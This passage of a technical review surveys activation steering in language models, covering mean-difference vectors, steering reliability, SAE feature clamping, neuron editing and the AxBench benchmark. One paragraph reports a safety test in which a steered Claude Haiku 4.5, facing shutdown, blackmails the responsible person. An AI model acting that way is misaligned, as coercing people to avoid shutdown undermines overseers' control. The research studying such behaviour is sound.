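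Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the wrong effect on almost half of the questions. The average effect in those datasets was still positive, so a user who saw only the average would not know how often steering went wrong.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters during extraction, as in the worked example, but on many datasets the two models they studied were still easier to steer when the trait's answer was a particular letter, or was "Yes" rather than "No". Suppose the slope is 1.5 when the trait's answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. The trait then contributes 0.5, and the letter adds 1 for A and subtracts 1 for B. The average slope of 0.5 fairly measures the trait's contribution, but the vector still steers the wrong way on the half of the questions where the trait's answer is B.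 Balanced training data can't prevent this if the later layers respond differently to the same vector depending on the letters in the question.

They tested transfer by adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the plain prompt mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. On average, though, steering had a smaller effect after the prompt changed, which rank correlations don't show. Transfer was also somewhat worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. That correlation was weak, but it is a concern because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

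### What the pairs reveal in advance

Besides agreement between the pairs' difference vectors, Braun found a second property that predicts which traits are steerable, using 36 datasets and one layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. It is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean-difference vector. Project all the activations onto it, and let m⁺ and m⁻ be the averages of the two groups and s⁺ and s⁻ their standard deviations. The discriminability index is

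d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

The statistic d′ measures how many standard deviations apart the groups are. Traits with a high d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. If n difference vectors have length 1 and an average cosine of c with one another, their mean has length

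√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With Braun's 250 pairs, the vector's length is about 0.71 for c = 0.5 and 0.32 for c = 0.1, so the same coefficient makes an edit more than twice as large when the pairs agree more. The link between agreement and backfiring is better evidence, because for small edits the vector's length doesn't change the sign of its effect.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a linear direction poorly approximates how the model represents a trait. That would produce scattered differences, but so would badly written questions or a dataset that mixes several traits. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly and tended to fail on the same datasets, so rewording the prompts evidently doesn't fix the problem.

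Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose which layers to steer. Choosing a layer usually means trying every candidate at several strengths, which took 110 runs per trait in their set-up. They instead calculated d′ at each layer, which needs no extra runs of the model, and steered only at the three layers where it was highest. This took 15 runs and, in the median case, recovered 97% of the improvement from the full search. They used three newer models, so d′ is informative beyond the one model that Braun studied.

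### Does the vector carry the trait or the letter?

The letters in the worked example cancel because the trait's answer alternates between A and B. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested what a vector encodes when each letter keeps the same meaning. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected, and assigned these labels to A, B and C respectively throughout extraction. They built the vectors from pairs of situations with different labels, using activations recorded just before the model answered.

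They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters meant. If a vector for "expected" carries the meaning, it should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected". If it carries the letter, it should still favour C. These are the average changes in log-likelihood over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the original meaning |
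|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors mostly followed the letters, but they also seem to have captured some of the meaning. Suppose a vector only raised one letter, lowered another by the same amount and left the third alone. The last column should then average about −1.5 over the two rows in which all three labels moved, and zero over the three rows in which two labels swapped. The actual averages are −0.65 and 0.92, each about 0.9 higher than an effect on letters alone would produce.

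Most of the vector's push towards the original answer letters comes from a small part of it. Gao and colleagues isolated the vector's component along the directions that most affect the model's choice of letter. This component made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of the push. When they instead recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%.

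The result gives a clear reason not to keep the letters fixed, but it is weaker evidence about the standard recipe because the two groups steered at different depths. Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, about 40% of the way through the network, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly used layers about 75% of the way through. When Gao and colleagues tried the halfway point, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the letter.

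The letter effect also varied between models and datasets. Qwen followed the meaning more in a larger test that also changed the order of the options and their symbols. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on the task. But they steered at middle layers in that test, so depth could explain the difference just as well.

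### From multiple choice to free text

Gao and colleagues also tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors on open-ended questions, using three language models as judges. The judges' ratings agreed closely with human ratings on 180 answers. The hallucination vector worked in both formats. The sycophancy vector failed on the multiple-choice questions, much as it had in the original 13B results, but made free-form answers clearly more sycophantic. The refusal vector increased refusal on the multiple-choice questions but not in free-form answers. Multiple-choice results can therefore be wrong in either direction about whether a vector works on free text.

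Hundia and colleagues built vectors directly from free text. They used a system prompt to tell the model to show a trait or its opposite. They tried building the vector from activations averaged over all the response tokens, from those at the last response token, and from those at the last prompt token.

The choice made a large difference for some traits. For survival instinct in Qwen3.5-9B, steering at the best layer raised the judge's score from 0.39 to 0.45 with the first kind of vector, from 0.33 to 0.47 with the second, and from 0.41 to 0.99 with the third. The test had only 32 prompts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Tan and colleagues described many behaviours as unsteerable, but this result suggests that a trait can look unsteerable merely because the vector came from the wrong token.

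Choosing layers by d′ carried over well to free text for vectors averaged over the whole response, and less well for the other two kinds of vector. In the multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues projected each answer's activations onto the mean-difference vector. For three of the five traits, the sign of the projection almost perfectly predicted whether the answer had the trait, but in free text the sign predicted this inconsistently.

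### Four ways to build a vector for honest reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. People can monitor this text for signs of trouble, but it is less useful if it leaves out what decided the answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a misleading cue to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a wrong option. They then tried to make three models mention the cue in their reasoning.

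They built vectors in four ways:

- the mean difference between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't
- the same difference computed from template sentences instead of the model's own reasoning
- a vector optimized to make the model mention the specific cue
- a vector optimized to make the model resolve to consider any hints in the problem

All four vectors were scaled to the same length and added at the same layer. On questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, each vector raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that mentioned the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

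The test questions mattered much more. Steering the same model had a far smaller effect on two other question sets, about 10 points on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Lack of room for improvement can't explain this, because the model mentioned the cue in only about half of its unsteered answers on GPQA. In Gemma-3 4B, the effect was close to zero everywhere.

Vectors also transferred well. On GPQA, a vector made with one cue worked about as well as one made with the cue used in the test. Vectors made from BBH or MMLU did not help Qwen-3.5 9B on those datasets, but did work on GPQA.

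Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets were hard to steer in Llama and in Qwen, and Braun traced the difficulty to the training pairs. But each of their vectors came from the same dataset as the plain test questions, so either the pairs or the questions could have caused a weak effect. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the two separately, most of the difference came from the test questions. It is unclear whether this holds for traits like sycophancy, since the behaviour they tested, mentioning a cue, is narrower.

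None of the four vectors was a probe vector, so the similar scores don't show whether a mean difference steers better than a probe's weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes only to choose the layer, and on GPQA a probe's accuracy didn't predict how well steering worked.

They also checked that steering hadn't simply made the models attend more to the cue. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B chose the cued answer 32% of the time without steering and 35% with it. The share of those answers that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. This is the desired effect, although mentioning a cue doesn't prove that the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer.

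### Fluency and other side effects

Panickssery and colleagues found that text quality fell as they raised the steering multiplier, and they limited their tests to a range in which the text stayed readable. Some of this damage may be avoidable. Their method edits every generated token, and they suggest that editing fewer, better-chosen tokens might give a better balance between steering and text quality.

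Hundia and colleagues found that high steering strengths often produced nonsense, which a language model judge could misclassify as hallucination, the trait they were steering towards. They scored fluency separately and accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 responses were at least partly fluent. Without such a filter, a search for the strongest effect will tend to pick settings that produce incoherent text.

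Even moderate steering can impair a model's performance on knowledge questions. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct answer on MMLU questions reduced to two options. It was 0.63 without steering and 0.57 after they subtracted the hallucination vector. Guessing would score 0.5, so this vector removed almost half of the model's margin over chance, although Panickssery and colleagues describe the effects on MMLU as insignificant overall. The vectors of Nguyen and colleagues lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. They also made 2 to 3% more of the reasoning texts degenerate, meaning incoherent or stuck in a loop.

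*SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, tests whether steering one trait changes others, which accuracy and fluency scores don't measure. It applies five steering methods to bias, harmful output and hallucination, and measures behaviours the edit wasn't meant to change, such as sycophancy and commonsense moral judgement. On a Qwen and a Llama model, the results depended on the combination of method, model and target, and poor combinations severely affected the other behaviours.

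### Steering along a curve

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, argues that much of the trouble with steering comes from moving activations in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues illustrate the problem using days of the week in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a rough circle, in the order of the week.

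A straight line between two points on a circle passes through the inside of the circle. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the line between them is only cos(77°), or 0.22, from the centre. No day has activations there, and the point is not especially close to any of the seven. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that the straight path can make the model predict words that aren't days of the week.

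The proposed remedy is to fit a smooth curve through the seven averages and move along it. If h₀ and h₁ are the averages for the starting and final day, the two paths are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the two days' positions along the curve, and s turns a position into activations. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the curved path passes between Tuesday and Wednesday.

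Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activations with points along the curved path and the straight one, and measured how far its output probabilities were from those it produces naturally. For weekdays, this distance was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the straight path's distance was on average 2.8 times as large. In a small video model of a car on a hill, the straight path blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination, while the curved path moved it smoothly.

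Part of this advantage is expected, because the curve was fitted to the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it should produce those days on the way. A second experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues provides better evidence. They started from natural-looking sequences of outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did, although the match was much looser for ages than for the other tasks.

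The straight and curved paths also end at the same point, so a straight edit of exactly the right size can turn Monday into Thursday. The curve matters for partial changes and for edits whose right size is unknown. Trait edits are usually in the second group, because "more sycophantic" has no natural endpoint, and a large coefficient can push the activations past anything the model normally produces. That fits the loss of fluency at high strength, but it doesn't show that traits have curved representations, because going too far along a straight one would also leave the normal range.

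Wurgaft and colleagues tested only concepts with a known structure, such as a cycle or a sequence, and needed labelled examples of every value. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) needs no labels because it learns the curved surface from the activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies a related method to behaviours in two small chat models, and finds it most effective where the activations curve most. One of its measures, a linear classifier's score for the steered activations, shows that they moved to the right region but not that the text changed as intended. A simple check for a trait like sycophancy would be to group responses by how sycophantic they are, average the activations at each level, and see whether the averages lie on a line.

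## Language-model neurons and features set by hand

The trait vectors for chat models mostly came from large sets of contrasting texts. A hand-designed edit needs no such texts, but someone has to find a unit that controls the trait and choose the unit's value.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) was an early success. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, only to predict the next character. The network had no labels for good and bad reviews, but one of its 4,096 units tracked whether the text was positive or negative. The team noticed this "sentiment neuron" because a linear probe gave it an unusually large weight, and they then set its value by hand. The network wrote favourable reviews when they held the unit at a positive value and hostile ones when they held it at a negative value.

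*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the early findings that neurons match recognizable concepts. Reviews may be a favourable case, though, because knowing whether the writer is pleased helps predict almost every sentence. A general-purpose model has far more concepts to represent, and many researchers came to doubt that its neurons had such clear roles and turned to sparse autoencoder features instead.

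### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamped such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model made by Anthropic. The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation vector x into feature strengths, from which its decoder rebuilds x:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢuᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's strength, uᵢ is its direction and b is a constant vector. The reconstruction x̂ is imperfect and leaves an error e = x − x̂. To clamp feature j, the team replaced fⱼ with a chosen value c, decoded again and added the error back, so the whole edit adds (c − fⱼ)uⱼ to x.

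Without the last step, the edit would also delete everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A given feature is inactive on most tokens, so fⱼ is zero there and the clamp adds the same vector, cuⱼ. So in practice, clamping is nearly the same as adding an ordinary steering vector.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model for a day in May 2024, and it brought up the bridge in many kinds of conversations. The edit had a powerful effect, but such widespread mentions of the bridge are poor evidence of precision.

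### Twenty-nine features and two kinds of bias test

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) measured the precision of feature steering in the same model. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the millions available by looking at the texts that activated them. They then added a constant along the feature's direction, which differs from clamping only where the feature is already active.

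The researchers measured social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test that covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability. They also used multiple-choice questions that asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. They tested general knowledge with MMLU and medical knowledge with PubMedQA to check whether changing a feature to reduce bias also made the model less capable.

They tried nine steering factors between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy held up best between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Within it, many features had the expected effect, but some had equally large effects elsewhere:

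| Feature raised | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to almost 0 |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The immigration feature barely affected opinions on immigration, while the abortion feature affected opinions on immigration a lot. The gender feature had the opposite effect from the one its label might suggest. Durmus and colleagues point out that an automated method produced the labels from the texts that activate each feature. A label can therefore describe a feature's topic correctly without showing whether raising the feature makes the model more or less biased.

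Some of these side effects may come from associations the model has learned rather than from a flaw in the edit. People who oppose abortion are more likely to oppose immigration too, so a model steered toward one opinion may also express the other. Preliminary tests support this explanation, since prompting the model to take a stance was about as specific as steering it. The explanation doesn't account for why the immigration feature had so little effect.

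Two features worked well. Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" to a factor of 5 lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the score for age by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Raising "neutrality and impartiality" also lowered bias in all nine categories, but may have slightly reduced accuracy. Both results are for multiple-choice questions, and the edits changed how the model processed the question as well as how it answered. Steering only the response might have been more precise.

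*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar drawback in a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini. Raising a refusal feature made the model harder to trick into giving harmful answers, but the model also refused more harmless requests and did worse on general benchmarks.

### Features that look alike but steer differently

The parts of the network that a feature feeds into might reveal its effect when the texts that activate it don't. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), compared two features that both responded to the word "green" and seemed to promote green-related words. When the model answered what colour grass is, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the question asked for the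 hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature steered the answer to a given prompt, and a language model ranked the features to identify it. The score was 0 if the right feature came first and 1 if it came last, so guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes gave 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead gave 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. The groups were designed to be hard, but the results show how easily someone could choose the wrong feature from its label.

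The choice of feature can matter for safety. In one test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 finds out that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. It normally recognizes the test and refuses. Goel and colleagues raised several features related to desperation, and only one made the model blackmail the person. That feature was connected to others for acting on desperation, while the rest were connected to features for talking about it.

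### The dispute over what a neuron does

Hand-designed edits would be simpler if a person could use the model's own neurons without an autoencoder. The older view was that neurons mix unrelated concepts too much for this to work. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. A 2023 study of a small language model seemed to confirm the problem, since the model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

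Cammarata now thinks this evidence was misread. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B examined neuron "poles", meaning a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and it describes the jobs neurons appear to have in ordinary text. It doesn't measure the effect of setting a neuron to a chosen value.

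The essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts, a coauthor of CausalGym, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton, whose team edited the CoinRun agent, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

The companion study by Tigges and colleagues did change activations, in a different Qwen model. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero in each forward pass, which raised its loss on text by only 2.9%. They also found that descriptions of neurons were most accurate for strong activations, which is a reason for hand-designed edits to use values near the top of a neuron's normal range. Removing weak activations tests which ones the model needs, but it doesn't test whether raising a neuron's activation produces the behaviour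 in its description.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, similarly found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. A sparse set can still contain many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, rising from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. These results suggest that changing one neuron in a large model will often have little effect, even if the neuron's meaning is clear. They do not test the 90% estimate.

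### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different ends of the neuron. An MLP neuron in a language model adds

m w

to the residual stream, where m is its activation and w is a fixed vector of output weights. The inputs that activate it can vary widely, but it always adds a multiple of w. Clamping m to a value c therefore adds (c − m)w, the same kind of edit as clamping a feature.

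In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

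One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the word when its activation is negative, so raising the activation would push the model away from "John". Anyone setting the neuron by hand therefore has to know the sign as well as the meaning, as with some channels in the Sokoban agent.

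Facts are harder to edit this way. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons' output vectors for steering. Either an AI agent or a similarity search chose the neurons, based on what activated them and what they contributed. The vectors steered about as well as trained methods. This is the most direct evidence that understanding neurons can be enough to steer a language model, although software did most of the interpreting.

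In a much larger experiment, the *Neuron Persona Library* tested neurons without first working out what they did. It pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing one neuron up produced a reply that described the model as a smallpox virus.

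These pushes were very large. The first attempt added a vector 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, and an incoherent reply led to another attempt with a weaker push. The number of retries implies that at least 38% of first attempts failed. The replies were also somewhat unstable, since 44 of 580 clear personas did not reappear when the model answered in differently arranged batches. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how many personas depend on the particular neuron, and testing other prompts would show whether they last beyond one question.

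### Letting a difference vector choose the components

A person can't inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used a mean-difference vector to choose which ones to change, much as the StyleGAN2 study had used a difference to find single channels. They sorted a model's responses by whether they showed a trait, then computed a vector v for the output of each attention and MLP block. Each attention head and each MLP neuron received a score

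g = cos(v, Wμ)

where W holds the component's output weights and μ is its average input. A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards the trait, and a negative one that it pushes away. The strength of the edit is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / r

where t is a threshold and r controls the overall size. If both are 0.1, a component with a score of 0.3 gets a strength of 2, one with −0.2 gets −1, and one with 0.05 stays as it was.

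The method then changes the component's weights. Its effect is easier to see in the activations. Let z be the amount that the component adds along v for some input, and let v̂ be v scaled to length 1. The edit changes this amount to

(1 + λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖) z

and leaves the rest of the component's output alone. If ‖Wᵀv̂‖ is 4, the strengths of 2 and −1 multiply z by 1.5 and 0.75. The edit therefore amplifies components that favour the trait and weakens those that oppose it. When a component adds nothing along v, the edit adds nothing either, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes equally hard on every input.

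This resembles the multiplicative steering that Durmus and colleagues had suggested as an alternative to adding a constant. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that a different weight edit the AI model GPT-6 Astra devised for a small Qwen model also amounted to steering with a strength that depends on the input.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of activation steering and measured other abilities with maths, coding and reasoning tests. These are its gains over the best steering method when performance on those tests was equal:

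| Goal | Models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.2% |
| Preferring true answers | Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.8% |
| Shortening written reasoning | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 12.2% |

The baseline closest to adding the same vector directly adds a vector to the output of every attention and MLP block. Steer2Edit balanced the trait with other abilities better than this baseline on all three goals, but its lead over CAA was less consistent. CAA nearly matched Steer2Edit on refusal in Mistral but hardly shortened reasoning, perhaps because it edited a single layer and the relevant neurons were spread across many.

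Tuning could account for some of these gains. Sun and colleagues chose Steer2Edit's three settings by searching on separate validation data, while the block-level method had only one setting, its strength. They also fixed CAA's layer a third of the way through the network, although Hundia and colleagues had found that the choice of layer matters a good deal.

The method mostly changed a small number of attention heads for refusal and truthfulness, and it changed MLP neurons throughout the network for reasoning length. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence of where the model encodes each behaviour. However, Wang and Veitch could often steer truthfulness just as well through randomly chosen heads, which is a reason for caution about that inference.

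## Five hundred concepts in one benchmark

Most of the comparisons so far cover only a few properties, and each team chose its own models and tests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve methods on the same models and the same lists of 500 concepts. The methods include a mean-difference vector, a probe vector, SAE features, prompting and fine-tuning.

### How the benchmark works

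The concepts are labels that a language model wrote for SAE features, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". Wu and colleagues drew 500 labels each for layers 10 and 20 of the chat model Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B.

Each concept has 144 training examples. In 72 of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction while working the concept into its answer. The other 72, which are reused for every concept, are Gemma's ordinary answers to different instructions. The two sets are not paired counterfactual inputs, because they differ in their instructions, in which model wrote the answers, and often in subject. For a programming concept, all the positive examples use coding instructions, while about 70% of the negative examples are general text. A mean difference computed from these examples includes these other differences as well as the concept.

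To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten new instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The total is the harmonic mean

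3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any rating is zero.

In one example, the concept is positive sentiment and the instruction is to explain natural selection. A prompted model compared nature to an artist at work. It scored 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two measures, for a harmonic mean of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Steering with an SAE feature produced a report on natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. This response scored one point lower for relevance, so its harmonic mean was 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. A weak edit with another method left out the concept and scored 0, 2 and 1. Its harmonic mean is 0, although its ordinary average is 1.

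### Equal at detecting, unequal at steering

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each vector could detect its concept in new text. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the four places for ten of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
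|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

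(The win rates come from the paper's table. Its text gives higher ones for ReFT-r1 and the mean difference.)

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. The detection test is fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Still, the probe's result shows that it found something correlated with the concept.

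Length probably doesn't explain the gap this time, because Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1 and tuned the steering strength separately for each concept. They chose the probe's training settings by how well it detected concepts, so a probe tuned for steering might do better. But they chose ReFT-r1's settings the same way, and it steered much better than either vector.

The most likely explanation is that probe vectors transfer badly to new kinds of text, which also fits the results of the tests on truth and grammar. AxBench trains on one set of instructions and tests on another, whereas *CausalGym*, where the probe vector steered better, uses the same sentence templates for training and testing.

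The lowest scores need to be compared with those of an unsteered model, because some concepts, such as statements about the nature of things, turn up in ordinary answers. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), three unsteered models averaged about 0.16 on 50 AxBench concepts. The models and concepts differ from those in the original test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the SAE features achieved almost nothing on average and that the probe vectors made the answers worse than no steering. The probe's win rate of 43% looks better, probably because ties count as half a win and many pairs of answers tie at or near zero.

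### What more strength costs

Raising the strength steadily lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. The best strength therefore balances the two scores, and a method scores well if it can add the concept before the answer goes off topic. The mean difference scored much higher in the earlier layer of each model (0.297 and 0.322) than in the later one (0.178 and 0.158).

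Under the harmonic mean, a method can score well despite quite a lot of damage to fluency or instruction following. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also tested counting a result only if its fluency and instruction ratings cleared a minimum. Scores dropped sharply once that minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most.

A false explanation of natural selection could get a perfect instruction rating, because the judge is told to consider only whether the text is on the same topic as the instruction. The published examples also contain rating mistakes. One ReFT-r1 answer is entirely about laughter and picnics, yet its listed ratings are 0 for positive sentiment and 2 for relevance to natural selection.

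### ReFT-r1, a vector trained on its effect

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 to combine detection and steering in one direction w. During training, it first scores each token by ReLU(hᵢ · w), where hᵢ is the token's activation vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then averages the k highest scores and adds that multiple of w to every token:

hᵢ → hᵢ + m w, with m = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest scores)

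Training adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the positive examples, with a penalty on scores outside the top k. If the scores are 4, 2, 0.1 and 0 and k is 2, the edit adds 3w at every token, because 3 is the mean of the top two scores, and the penalty applies to the 0.1. Training therefore favors a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and makes the model write about the concept. After training, the method adds a fixed multiple of w, as with a mean difference.

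The supervised steering vector in the last row of the table is trained on only the second half of this objective, without the detection part. Since it scored only 0.026, Wu and colleagues suggest that learning the two jointly may be crucial. That is less convincing after *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, in which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The supervised vector raised the concept rating by 0.71 and ReFT-r1 by 0.68, although the supervised vector did more damage to relevance and fluency. In the original test, the supervised vector scored 0.001 at the same layer of the same model, so something probably went wrong with its training or scaling there.

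### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a short prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples, and the researchers put it before the instruction. Prompting beat every other method on average and gained most from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 to about 1.07. This makes sense because models trained to follow instructions get better at it with size, while there is no similar reason to expect a vector's effect to improve.

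The fine-tuning baselines train on the positive examples only. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and because of its cost it was run on only 20 concepts in the smaller model. LoRA trains small additions to some of the weights. LoReFT leaves the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations at four layers, so it could equally count as steering. It scored second only to prompting, which suggests that activation edits can work well when they are trained for their effect and aren't limited to adding one vector at one layer.

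Prompting's lead has grown on some newer models. In *MAxBench* (2026), prompting scored 1.77 on AxBench with Gemma-3-27B and 1.70 with Llama-3.1-8B, close to the maximum of 2. DiffMean-r1, a mean-difference method, scored 0.56 on both. Prompting scored lower than one of the steering methods only on the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B. DiffMean-r1 also scored higher than ReFT-r1 on all four models, the reverse of the original order. The scores vary widely, but this reversal is a reason not to treat ReFT-r1's lead over simple subtraction as settled.

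### Are SAE features bad for steering, or badly chosen?

The SAE result drew the most objections. Wu and colleagues concede that the result is partly due to the automated labels, since these tend to describe single words more than broader ideas.

As a remedy, they tried picking the feature that best detects the concept in the training examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks, that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering.

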